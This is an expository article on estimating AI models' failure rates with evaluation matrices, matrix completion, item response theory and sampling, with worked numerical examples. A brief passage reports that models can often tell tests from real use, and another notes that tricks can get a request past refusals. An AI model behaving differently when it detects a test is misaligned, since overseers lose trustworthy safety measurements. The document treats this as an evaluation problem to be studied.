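# Active sampling and matrix completion for estimating failure rates of AI models

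## The evaluation matrix and the failure rates it is used to estimate

Developers and outside testers measure how safe or reliable an AI model is by giving it a large set of prompts and counting how often its answers fall short of some standard. Running every model on every prompt costs too much, so they run only some of these tests and estimate the other results. One statistical technique for this, matrix completion, predicts the missing results from the observed ones, including those of other models. Another, active sampling, chooses which prompts to test next so that a small number of tests gives a precise estimate.

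Active sampling and matrix completion both work on an evaluation matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per prompt. In this invented example, 1 means the model failed, 0 means it passed, and ? means nobody has tested that cell.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 | Prompt 7 | Prompt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
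| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | ? | 1 | ? | ? | ? | 0 | ? | ? |

The eight columns are the prompt bank, a fixed set of prompts. Models A to D are historical models, which have already been tested on most of the bank. The bottom row is the target model, whose failure rate the evaluator wants to estimate. It has failed one of its two tests, which alone would give an estimate of 50%. But the prompt it failed was prompt 2, which three of the four historical models also failed, even though the historical models failed only 8 of their 28 tests overall. Judging by these historical results, 50% is probably too high.

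The matrix has M rows and N columns, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if model i failed on prompt j and 0 if it passed. Much of the literature records success instead. A success score z converts by y = 1 − z, so an accuracy of 88% is a failure rate of 12%, and an accuracy interval of 85% to 91% becomes a failure-rate interval of 9% to 15%. The interval's width stays the same, but an error of a given size can matter more for a failure rate than for an accuracy. One percentage point is small relative to an accuracy of 98% but is half of a failure rate of 2%.

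### Why most cells stay empty

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) splits an evaluation into running the model, scoring its output and averaging the scores. Averaging is practically free, but running and scoring cost money for every cell. They cost the most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools. According to figures collected in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one pass over the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026, depending on the model. That is $1.43 to $1.87 a cell. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a similar average for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. Cells cost far more in PaperBench, where an agent tries to replicate published machine-learning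 papers. According to Hugging Face, each paper costs about $400 to run and $66 to grade.

Evaluation costs vary by both benchmark and model. The project's own paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), found that benchmarks differ by orders of magnitude in total cost, with the cheapest averaging $13 per evaluation. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, running the same tasks cost from $42.61 for the cheapest model to $3,271.57 for the most expensive. Missing entries are therefore likely to be concentrated in the rows of the strongest models, which are often the rows a safety evaluator cares about most. Time is also short. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

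Ordinary question-and-answer tests are much cheaper per cell, but their matrices are very large. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) compiled results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions, or about 95 million cells.

Evaluators can spend less on scoring by using a cheap automatic grader, but they must still run the model. Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of each cell by stopping an agent's run early once its outcome looks predictable. Leaving a cell empty and predicting its value avoids the cost of both running the model and scoring its output, as Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *CollabEval*, their method for evaluating models by matrix completion.

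### Four quantities that go by the name of failure rate

The simplest is the rate over the fixed bank, the average of the target's row if every cell were filled:

θ = (yᵢ₁ + yᵢ₂ + … + yᵢN) / N

Wu and colleagues estimate this quantity, expressed as an accuracy. They treat the results as fixed but unknown, so the only randomness is in which prompts the evaluator tests. Once all N cells are filled, θ is known exactly. They chose this target because benchmark designers often include many adversarial and edge cases, so the prompt bank may not represent any wider population of requests.

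Fisch and colleagues instead assume that the N prompts are independent draws from some distribution, and they estimate the average failure rate over that distribution. Even a full row leaves some error in this estimate, because another set of prompts from the same source would have given a somewhat different rate. If a bank of 1,000 prompts shows a failure rate of 12%, for example, the standard error of the population rate is about one percentage point. Two evaluators with identical data can therefore correctly report different intervals if one is estimating the failure rate on the bank and the other the rate over the distribution.

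The rate in deployment weights each kind of prompt by how often users send it, and it can differ greatly from both of the rates above. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares failure rates on a prompt bank with those in deployment for OpenAI's models. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic that excluded enterprise and API use, automatic graders flagged harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses by GPT-5.4. On Challenging Prompts, a bank that OpenAI assembled from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, the rate was 21.0%, about 330 times as high.

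A gap of that size matters because the two rates often do not move together. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the deployment rate for violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, while the bank rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Across 27 such comparisons of successive models, the bank rate moved in the same direction as the deployment rate 16 times, little better than chance. Reweighting the bank's prompts to match real traffic might correct part of this mismatch, but it cannot correct any difference in how models behave when tested. Models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

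Finally, each single cell has a failure probability, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same model may refuse a dangerous request on one run and comply on the next. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each run of one prompt on one model, at fixed settings, as a biased coin toss with an unknown chance of failure. He calls the independence of the tosses a practical approximation. If a server disturbance affects several runs, the resulting error bars are too narrow.

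Each 0 or 1 in the matrix is the result of a single run, and the same prompt may give a different result on another run. A failure rate of 10% across the prompt bank might mean that the model always fails on a tenth of the prompts, or that it fails on every prompt one time in ten. One run per cell is not enough to distinguish these cases. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that even prompts with no failures in five runs differ predictably in their chance of failing later.

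### Random sampling as the baseline

Every method for the target's row has to beat a simple competitor: draw n prompts from the bank at random, each with the same chance, run them, and report the share that failed. This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the draw its average equals the bank rate p. A single draw misses p by some amount, and the variance measures the average squared miss. One test has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent tests divides that by n. The square root is the standard error:

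SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the target fails 12 of 100 tests. The estimate is 12%, and substituting 0.12 for the unknown p gives a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/100), or 3.25 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 5.6% to 18.4%. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes 400 tests, and an interval of plus or minus one point takes about 4,060. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, those 4,060 tests would cost roughly $7,500 for one model and one failure rate.

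If the bank holds only 1,000 prompts and the evaluator never tests one twice, the 100 tests cover a tenth of the bank. The standard error for the bank rate is then multiplied by √(900/999), which narrows the interval slightly, to between 6.0% and 18.0%. This reduction does not apply to the population rate.

The 95% describes the procedure's coverage, which is how often the interval would contain the true value if the whole draw were repeated many times. With 100 tests and a true failure rate of 12%, the textbook interval has coverage of 94.9%. With a true rate of 1%, coverage is well below 95%, because 37% of samples of 100 contain no failures, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width at zero.

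Researchers compare methods by effective sample size, the number of uniformly random tests that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n × (variance of random sampling) / (variance of the method)

If a method reduced the standard error in the worked case from 3.25 to 2 points, its 100 tests would be as precise as 264 random ones. Published results can be compared in the same way. Fisch and colleagues report intervals up to 30% narrower than those of classical sampling, which corresponds to about twice the sample size. Wu and colleagues report four to five times the effective sample size when the historical rows are complete. Both groups used mostly tests of correctness or answer quality, which models often fail, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for a safety failure that occurs on one prompt in a thousand.

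The larger figure may partly reflect a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling selects each question independently at random, then divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of tests, n, even if the actual number differs. For a model with accuracy a, this estimate has a variance of about a/n, while the share of tested questions answered correctly has a variance of a(1 − a)/n. At 40% accuracy, these are 0.40/n and 0.24/n. If the published multipliers follow the formula as written, part of the gain comes from the baseline's extra variance. Wu and colleagues also compare their method with the best of several stronger baselines, chosen after the fact in the baselines' favour. The gain in that comparison is 1.8 to 2.4, which is probably the safer figure to use.

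### Why a cell is empty

What an evaluator can conclude from the filled cells depends on why the others are empty. The easiest case is when cells are empty purely by chance, which statisticians call missing completely at random. The filled cells are then a fair sample of the row. Fisch and colleagues assume that the pattern of empty cells is independent of the prompts. Wu and colleagues create most of their empty cells by deleting historical results at random.

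In other cases the evaluator chose the cells deliberately, using a sampling policy that gave each prompt a known probability of being tested. For example, suppose 100 prompts in a bank of 1,000 look dangerous. The evaluator tests each of these with probability 0.5 and each of the other 900 with probability 0.1, and finds 30 failures in 50 tests of the first group and 9 in 90 tests of the second. The raw failure rate is 39 out of 140, or 28%. But each tested prompt in the first group represents two prompts in the bank, and each in the second represents ten, so the estimated failure rate for the bank is (30 × 2 + 9 × 10)/1,000, or 15%. The uneven testing does not bias this estimate, because the evaluator knows the probabilities and none of them is zero.

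Missing cells are hardest to handle when outsiders don't know why they are missing, because no weights can correct for an unknown process. A developer may publish only flattering results, or an agent's run may crash on exactly the tasks it would have failed. Often the result exists but was never released. Hugging Face complains that evaluators report a single accuracy figure and almost never release reusable prompt-by-prompt results. Suppose a developer publishes 800 of 1,000 results, including 40 failures. The failure rate among the published results is 5%, but without further assumptions the bank rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all the missing cells are passes, to 24%, if all are failures.

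Which row has the gaps also matters. Missing cells in the historical rows, whatever the reason for them, may make the predictions for the target worse, but a method that corrects its predictions with randomly chosen tests of the target can still give a valid interval. Wu and colleagues prove this for their method in the limit of many tests, and in their exploratory runs with structured gaps in the history, coverage was still close to the nominal level. This correction does not solve the problem of unexplained gaps in the target's own row, and there is little research on this kind of gap. *N²* (2025), a software package and test bench for matrix completion whose examples include language-model evaluations, argues that benchmarks for these methods should include structured gaps and not rely only on synthetic matrices or recommender data.

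### Where the methods come from

The recommender data are there because online shops and film services worked with the same kind of table first, with customers as rows, products as columns and most ratings missing. They learned to predict a customer's rating from the ratings of people with similar taste. Human testing contributed item response theory, which explains each answer by the ability of the test taker and the properties of the question. Examiners use it to compare people who answered different questions. Survey sampling contributed the practice of drawing units with known, unequal probabilities and weighting the answers accordingly. Evaluators of AI models combine these methods in three operations. They predict the empty cells, usually from a few latent factors that models and prompts share, correct the predictions with real tests of the target model, and select which prompts to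 test. Fisch and colleagues predict and correct but choose prompts at random, while Wu and colleagues also select which prompts to test.

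## How missing cells are predicted from shared latent factors

An evaluator can predict an empty cell only if failures follow patterns shared across models and prompts. A model that fails one hard algebra prompt will probably fail others, and two models trained in similar ways will probably fail many of the same prompts. If a few such patterns account for most failures, the evaluator can describe each model and each prompt with a few numbers, and use them to calculate the chance of failure in any cell. Statisticians call these numbers latent factors because they can't be observed directly and must be inferred from the filled cells.

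### The factor model

Let uᵢ be the list of k numbers, or vector, that describes model i, and let vⱼ be the vector of the same length that describes prompt j. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a single number for the cell:

uᵢ·vⱼ = uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … + uᵢₖvⱼₖ

In the linear form of the factor model, the failure probability is the dot product itself, pᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ. The full matrix of failure probabilities then has rank k or lower, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same k rows. With ten factors, for example, 260,000 numbers, ten for each model and each question, determine the failure probabilities for all 95 million cells that Wu, Nair and Candès compiled. *Certifiable Evaluation*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, uses the linear form with added random noise for a matrix of models by whole tasks.

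A linear product can come out at −0.1 or 1.2, which makes no sense as a probability. The logistic form avoids this by passing the product through an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1:

pᵢⱼ = σ(uᵢ·vⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The product is the log-odds of failure, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the failure probability to the pass probability. A product of 0 gives a failure probability of 50%, a product of 2 gives 88%, and a product of −4 gives 1.8%. Wu and colleagues use the same form but code successes as 1, which only reverses the sign of the product.

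The data can determine only the products of the model and prompt vectors, and many different sets of vectors give the same products. For example, doubling the first entry of every model's vector and halving the first entry of every prompt's vector leaves all the products unchanged, and so does rotating both sets of vectors together. A fitted factor therefore doesn't have to match a skill that a person would name, such as mathematics or caution.

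### Item response models as special cases

Item response theory uses the same structure under other names. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives each test taker an ability θᵢ and each question a difficulty bⱼ, and sets the chance of a correct answer to σ(θᵢ − bⱼ). The chance of failure is then σ(bⱼ − θᵢ). The two-parameter model adds a discrimination aⱼ, which controls how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones, and gives a failure probability of σ(aⱼ(bⱼ − θᵢ)). Both are logistic factor models with two factors, some of whose entries are fixed in advance:

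| Model | Model vector u | Prompt vector v | Product u·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | (−θ, 1) | (1, b) | b − θ |
| Two-parameter | (−θ, 1) | (a, ab) | a(b − θ) |

For a prompt of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, a model of ability 0 fails with probability 73% and a model of ability 2 with probability 27%. If the prompt's discrimination is 3, the probabilities are 95% and 5%.

A three-parameter model adds a chance c that even a very weak test taker answers correctly. The failure probability becomes (1 − c)σ(a(b − θ)), so it cannot exceed 75% on a four-option question with c = 0.25. Because of the factor (1 − c), the model no longer has the form σ(u·v). *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits this model and the other two to language models.

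The one- and two-parameter models both give each AI model a single ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the two-parameter model therefore ranks AI models in the same order on every question, as long as discriminations are positive. It can't represent an AI model that refuses weapons requests more reliably than another but handles self-harm less reliably. The paper's method keeps the Rasch terms and adds a term for the distance between the AI model and the question in a shared space. A factor model with more free entries also removes the restriction. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a target that resembles one historical model on mathematics and another on creative writing, so neither alone predicts it well.

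Extra parameters help only if there is enough data to estimate them. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted all three item response models to results from 172 language models on 22 datasets. They measured fit by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The Rasch model scored 0.83 on hidden cells, and the two- and three-parameter models did no better, probably because 172 test takers were too few to estimate more parameters for each question. Giving each language model a separate ability on each dataset raised the score to 0.87.

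### Fitting by masked likelihood

The most direct way to find the vectors is to choose those that make the observed results most probable. An evaluator minimises this loss:

L = −Σ [yᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − yᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)] + λ(Σ|uᵢ|² + Σ|vⱼ|²)

The first sum runs over filled cells only, which is why the method is called masked. The second part penalizes long vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

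Fitting starts from small random vectors and improves them in repeated steps. For each filled cell, the algorithm computes the current prediction pᵢⱼ and the error yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ. It then moves uᵢ slightly in the direction (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)vⱼ and vⱼ slightly in the direction (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)uᵢ, and shrinks both slightly towards zero. A failure predicted at 10% has an error of 0.9, so it moves the vectors much further than a failure predicted at 90%, which has an error of 0.1. Once the loss stops falling, the evaluator computes σ(uᵢ·vⱼ) as the prediction for each empty cell.

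The penalty matters most for prompts with no failures. If none of 30 models failed a prompt, the best-fitting estimate of each model's failure probability on it is zero, and without a penalty the log-odds go to minus infinity. Truong and colleagues avoid this by removing questions on which every test taker got the same result. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but an evaluator who wants a failure rate over the whole bank has to keep such prompts, which may be most of the bank in a safety test.

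The penalty is also equivalent to a prior belief that the vectors' entries are normally distributed around zero. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models Across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2025) uses probabilistic matrix factorisation, a method built on such priors, to predict missing scores of models that handle both images and text.

### Fill, approximate, refill

Fisch and colleagues use a different algorithm that needs no likelihood. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a complete matrix into layers of rank one, ordered by size. The size of each layer is its singular value, and adding up the first r layers gives the closest possible matrix of rank r, measured by squared error. An evaluation matrix has gaps, so the algorithm has to guess first and improve the guesses:

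1. Fill each empty cell with the average of its row.
2. Decompose the filled matrix and keep only the first r layers.
3. Replace the guesses in the empty cells with the values from this approximation, leaving the real results alone.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In an invented example, model A fails prompt 1 on 80% of runs and prompt 2 on 40%. Model B fails prompt 1 on 40% of runs and hasn't been tested on prompt 2. The first guess for the missing value is B's row average, 40%. With one layer kept, successive rounds change the guess to 29%, 24% and 21%, approaching 20%. At 20%, B fails half as often as A on both prompts, as a single shared factor requires.

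Fisch and colleagues start with one layer, increase the number to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, and use 16 for the remaining rounds. With half of the target's cells filled, their final confidence intervals were on average 7.6% narrower than those from random sampling when the maximum was one layer, 12.5% narrower when it was 16 and 13.0% narrower when it was 32. The number of layers can't exceed the number of models. Their software-repair data cover 12 systems, so rounds with 16 layers reproduce the filled matrix exactly and change nothing.

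### Nuclear-norm minimisation

Choosing a rank in advance is awkward, and finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data is computationally very hard. Nuclear-norm minimisation replaces the rank with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. It finds the matrix that minimises the squared error on the filled cells plus λ times the nuclear norm. The problem is convex, so any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall.

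SoftImpute, a common algorithm for this problem, applies the penalty by subtracting a fixed amount from every singular value and setting any negative results to zero. With a subtraction of 2, singular values of 10, 4 and 1 become 8, 2 and 0. This removes the smallest layer and shrinks the others, so the strength of the penalty determines how many factors remain. For the linear form, penalising the squared lengths of u and v has the same effect as penalising the nuclear norm, provided each vector has at least as many entries as there are remaining layers.

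Fisch and colleagues compared four ways of completing the matrix within the same estimation procedure, with half of the target's cells filled. The neural network in this comparison predicts the target's score on a prompt from the historical models' scores on that prompt. The figures show how much narrower the final intervals were than those from random sampling.

| Completion method | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Software repair (SWE-bench) | Average over five datasets |
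|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter item response model | 1.7% | 5.9% | not available |
| Iterative singular value decomposition | 10.6% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Nuclear norm | 9.5% | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Neural network | 15.0% | 11.2% | 13.5% |

The item response model works only on pass-or-fail data, so it has results for just two datasets. Its weak results on MMLU are consistent with models having different strengths in different subjects, though a poorer fit could also explain them. The neural network did best on average, but its results varied more between tasks when fewer cells were filled, as they would be for an evaluator with a small budget. Narrowing an interval by 12.5% through random testing alone would take about 31% more tests.

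### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods compare the rows directly, without using vectors. They measure the distance between two models as the average squared difference between their results on the prompts both were tested on, then predict a missing cell from the models closest to the target model.

In the example matrix from the start, the target failed prompt 2 and passed prompt 6. Models A, B and C did the same, so their distance from the target is 0. Model D passed both, so its distance is 0.5. If the method uses only models at distance 0, the predicted chance that the target fails prompt 8 is 67%, because B and C failed it and A passed. The other predictions are 33% for prompt 1, 100% for prompt 5 and 0% for prompts 3, 4 and 7. Averaging these with the two real results gives a failure rate of 37.5% for the bank, lower than the 50% from the tests alone. This average can still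 be biased, because the predictions have not been checked against further tests of the target.

Two shared prompts provide little evidence for choosing neighbours. Because each result is either 0 or 1, many models will tie for closest until the target model has results on a fair number of prompts.

Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025), in *N²-Bench*, compare several versions of the method. The column version looks for similar prompts instead of similar models, and the two-sided version averages over cells whose row and column are both close. A version called doubly robust adds the row and column predictions and subtracts the two-sided one. With a single neighbouring model i′ and a single neighbouring prompt j′, it predicts

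ŷᵢⱼ = yᵢ′ⱼ + yᵢⱼ′ − yᵢ′ⱼ′

The prediction corrects for a constant gap between the target model and its neighbour. If the target scores 0.2 higher than the neighbour on prompt j′, its predicted score on prompt j is also 0.2 above the neighbour's.

Chin and colleagues found that methods that do well when cells are missing at random often do poorly on real data, and that nearest neighbours are more stable. On their health and film-rating tasks, nearest neighbours clearly beat a method that drops small singular values but only matched SoftImpute. Their one language-model task covers 15 models on 57 subjects, and each cell holds a distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates, so the results give little evidence about predicting single pass-or-fail results.

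### Choosing the number of factors

The model misses real differences between prompts if it has too few factors, and fits random variation in individual runs if it has too many. To choose the number of factors, evaluators hide some filled cells, fit the model to the rest with different numbers of factors, and compare the predictions with the hidden results.

Wu and colleagues repeat this five times with different hidden cells, tuning the penalty λ at the same time. They then apply the one-standard-error rule, which takes the simplest setting whose performance is within one standard error of the best. A useful baseline for the predictions is each prompt's average result over the historical models, which requires no factors. Truong and colleagues found that much of their predictive power came from question difficulty.

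Wu and colleagues score predictions of the hidden cells by the share that are correct, which works when passes and failures are both common. If only 1% of cells are failures, predicting a pass everywhere is 99% accurate, so accuracy can hardly distinguish a useful model from a useless one. The likelihood of the hidden results is a better measure in that case because it penalises a model more for giving a 0.1% chance of failure to a cell that failed than for giving it a 20% chance.

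Hiding cells at random also tests an easier task than the evaluator's. A historical row with a fifth of its cells hidden still has most of its results, while a target row may have almost none. A more realistic test hides whole rows and reveals a few cells at a time. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) does this with matrices of benchmark scores. It holds out about a tenth of the models, reveals their scores on between one and 15 benchmarks, and predicts the rest of their scores. On one sparse matrix, a standard regression method was hardly better than predicting each benchmark's average, even with 15 scores revealed per model.

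### Placing a target model

After each test of the target, Wu and colleagues update only the target's vector and hold the prompt vectors fixed at the values learned from historical models. Refitting the whole matrix each time would be slow and gain little, since one more result barely changes what is known about the prompts. They start with a normal distribution for the target's vector, whose mean û and covariance matrix Σ come from the historical models' vectors. This treats the target as a typical historical model at first, with uncertainty as wide as the spread among those models.

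Each result then changes the estimate. Suppose the target takes a prompt with vector v, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The update has three steps:

1. Calculate the predicted failure probability p = σ(û·v) and the weight w = p(1 − p).
2. Reduce the uncertainty: Σ_new = Σ − wΣvvᵀΣ/(1 + wvᵀΣv).
3. Move the estimate: û_new = û + Σ_new(y − p)v.

These formulas approximate the exact posterior distribution of u, which has no simple form, with a normal distribution that has the same slope and curvature at the old estimate. They are fast enough that a full run of Wu and colleagues' method over 2,200 target models and 12,000 questions takes under a minute on one GPU.

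In an invented example with two factors, all mathematics prompts have the vector (2, 0) and all writing prompts have (0, 2). The target starts at û = (0, 0), with a variance of 1 on each factor and no correlation, so its predicted failure probability is 50% on every prompt. It then fails one mathematics prompt.

The exact posterior peaks where the gradients of the log-likelihood and the log-prior cancel, which is the solution of 2(1 − σ(2u₁)) = u₁. This gives u₁ ≈ 0.52, while u₂ stays at 0. The predicted failure probability rises to σ(1.04), or about 74%, on similar mathematics prompts and remains 50% on writing prompts. The fast update, with p = 0.5 and w = 0.25, halves the variance on the first factor and moves the estimate to (0.5, 0), which gives a close prediction of 73% for the mathematics prompts. If the target fails a second mathematics prompt, the exact calculation raises the prediction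 to about 81%, and if it passes, the prediction returns to 50%.

The 74% is the prediction at the single most probable vector. Averaging over all the still-plausible vectors gives about 70%, because many of them lie closer to zero. Wu and colleagues use the single estimated vector, so their predictions can be somewhat too confident after only a few tests.

The writing prediction stayed at 50% only because the two factors were uncorrelated in the starting distribution. Suppose historical models that were bad at mathematics also tended to be bad at writing, with a correlation of 0.8. The same failure would then move the fast estimate to (0.5, 0.4) and raise the predicted failure rate on writing prompts to 69%, even though the new model had not been tested on any of them. This inference is sensible only if the new model resembles the historical ones.

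### How many results are needed

With k factors, a row has k unknown numbers, and each filled cell gives at most one equation about them. A row with fewer filled cells than factors therefore leaves some of the numbers undetermined. In the example, even knowing the target's exact log-odds on mathematics prompts would fix only u₁. Any value of u₂ would fit equally well, and the prediction for writing could be anything between 0% and 100%, so the 50% prediction came entirely from the prior.

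*One-sided Matrix Completion from Two Observations Per Row* (Cao, Liang and Valiant, 2023) shows that the problem is worse when every row has fewer filled cells than the rank r, because almost any choice of column vectors can then fit the data perfectly with suitable row vectors. *One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that accurate imputation is impossible in this case. The software will still fill every cell, because penalties and priors supply whatever the data lack, so a completed matrix is not evidence that the data were sufficient.

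Even then, the relationships between columns can be estimated by combining many rows, since two results from one row give a little information about how their columns are related. For pass-or-fail data, the quantity that both groups estimate is the share of rows in which two given columns both record a failure. Zhang and colleagues take the rows in which both columns are filled, divide the number of joint failures by the number of such rows, and prove that this estimate is unbiased. Some pairs of columns are never filled in the same row, so they use the low rank of the table of pairs to fill in its missing entries. Cao and colleagues prove that two filled cells per row are enough if the number of rows is at least of the order r²d log d, where d is the number of columns.

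Both results apply only when the matrix has at least as many rows as columns, but a prompt bank usually has more prompts than there are models. An evaluator can meet this requirement by transposing the matrix, so that each row is a prompt and each column is a model. For 50 models and five factors, the formula gives about 4,900 prompts, each tested on only two models, although the theory leaves a constant multiplier unspecified. The evaluator could learn from this which models tend to fail together, but not whether the target model fails a particular prompt.

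The proofs also require that the filled cells were chosen at random. Cao and colleagues use this assumption to rule out false solutions that fit the filled cells perfectly. Real collections of scores don't satisfy it. For example, the collection assembled for *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) over-represents popular models on popular benchmarks.

Estimating u takes at least as many filled cells as there are factors, and this minimum assumes exact values. A single pass or failure is a noisy measurement of a probability, so in practice many more cells are needed. Truong and colleagues dropped test takers with fewer than 30 results and questions with fewer than 30 test takers. The weight w = p(1 − p) in the update indicates roughly how the number needed grows when failures are rare. It is 0.25 for a prompt that the target fails half the time and about 0.02 for one that it fails 2% of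 the time, so a test of the second prompt adds roughly a thirteenth as much information about u.

Weak predictions can still help when later tests correct them. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the historical results, about two per prompt. Their method still did slightly better than the strongest alternative at most budgets, but not at the two largest, where they suspect it relied too heavily on noisy factors.

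### Models and prompts with no results

A row or column with no filled cells is called a cold start. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes models that have some results on a task from models that have none. If a model has none, predictions have to come from its results on other tasks and from other models' results on this one. If it has no results on any task, the factor model can only treat it as an average historical model. Information such as its developer, size or parent model might make the prediction more specific, and Wu and colleagues suggest using it in future versions of their method.

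Running the new model on a few prompts produces text, which gives more information than the passes and failures alone. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) compares a new model's responses with stored responses from earlier models and uses the similarities to predict its benchmark score. The paper reports the same average error as its baselines with substantially fewer queries.

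When a prompt is new, its wording can help predict its difficulty. Truong and colleagues convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and train a model to predict difficulty from it. They report that this works about as well as estimating difficulty from test results. Wu and colleagues tried something similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which they treated as if no model had been tested on it. They gave each question a weighted average of the vectors of similarly worded questions from another benchmark. The effective sample size was up to 1.32 times that of random sampling, a much smaller gain than with complete historical results.

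A cold start also affects which prompts get tested. *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (2024) hid all past scores for 15 subject areas of MMLU. Selection rules that need past scores never chose a prompt from those areas, while a rule based on embeddings could. The final estimates were still less accurate than with full data.

A test item's wording may be less useful for predicting results in safety tests than in examinations. Two requests for the same dangerous information can have very similar embeddings, even when one is blunt and the other contains a trick that gets past a model's refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab is planning a competition at the NeurIPS conference to test how well results can be predicted from descriptions of AI systems and test items. Entrants will receive attributes of both, with the items drawn from withheld benchmarks, and will have to predict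 each result without running the system.

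## Evidence for shared failure factors and where they break down

Matrix completion assumes that a few factors shared by all models account for most results. Researchers have tested this assumption on tables of benchmark scores, where each cell averages a model's results over many prompts, and on the evaluation matrix itself, where each cell is a result on a single prompt. A few factors can describe the averages very well and still explain little about single prompts, because averaging cancels effects specific to one model on one prompt.

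Suppose that 20% of models fail each of 500 prompts. The models' overall failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each model's results on different prompts are otherwise independent. On a single prompt, the variance across models is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Differences in overall failure rate account for 0.1² = 0.01 of that, or about 6%. Averaging over all 500 prompts shrinks the unexplained variance from 0.15 to 0.15/500 = 0.0003, so the same factor then accounts for 97% of the variance. An evaluator who saw only the averages might overestimate how well this factor predicts failures on individual prompts.

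### Average scores on whole benchmarks

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. When they hid some scores and predicted them with SoftImpute at different ranks, the error was lowest with two factors. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variance in each of the largest blocks of the table without gaps. This second result is weaker than it sounds because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six rows can have at most five factors once the column averages are subtracted.

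The first factor orders models by general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and agentic search. One of the five benchmarks most weakly linked to the capability factor is called "Safety". This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that evaluators can't infer a model's safety from its capability scores alone.

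Zeng and Papailiopoulos turned this structure into a prediction method called BenchPress. It predicts the log-odds of a score by adding an offset for the model's overall level, an offset for the benchmark's overall level, and a two-factor correction. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. Some of that error is probably unavoidable. They note that repeating a benchmark can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than 5.

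An error of 4.6 points is small when accuracy is 60%. When accuracy is 95%, the same error would put the predicted failure rate at 0.4% or 9.6% instead of 5%. BenchPress is more accurate on benchmarks where models have similar scores, which may help on tests that most models pass, but the median error doesn't show how well it predicts low failure rates.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed per new model, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten. The error fell partly because they counted each revealed score as an error of zero. Some of the models could have had as few as 21 scores, so ten revealed scores could make up almost half of a model's total.

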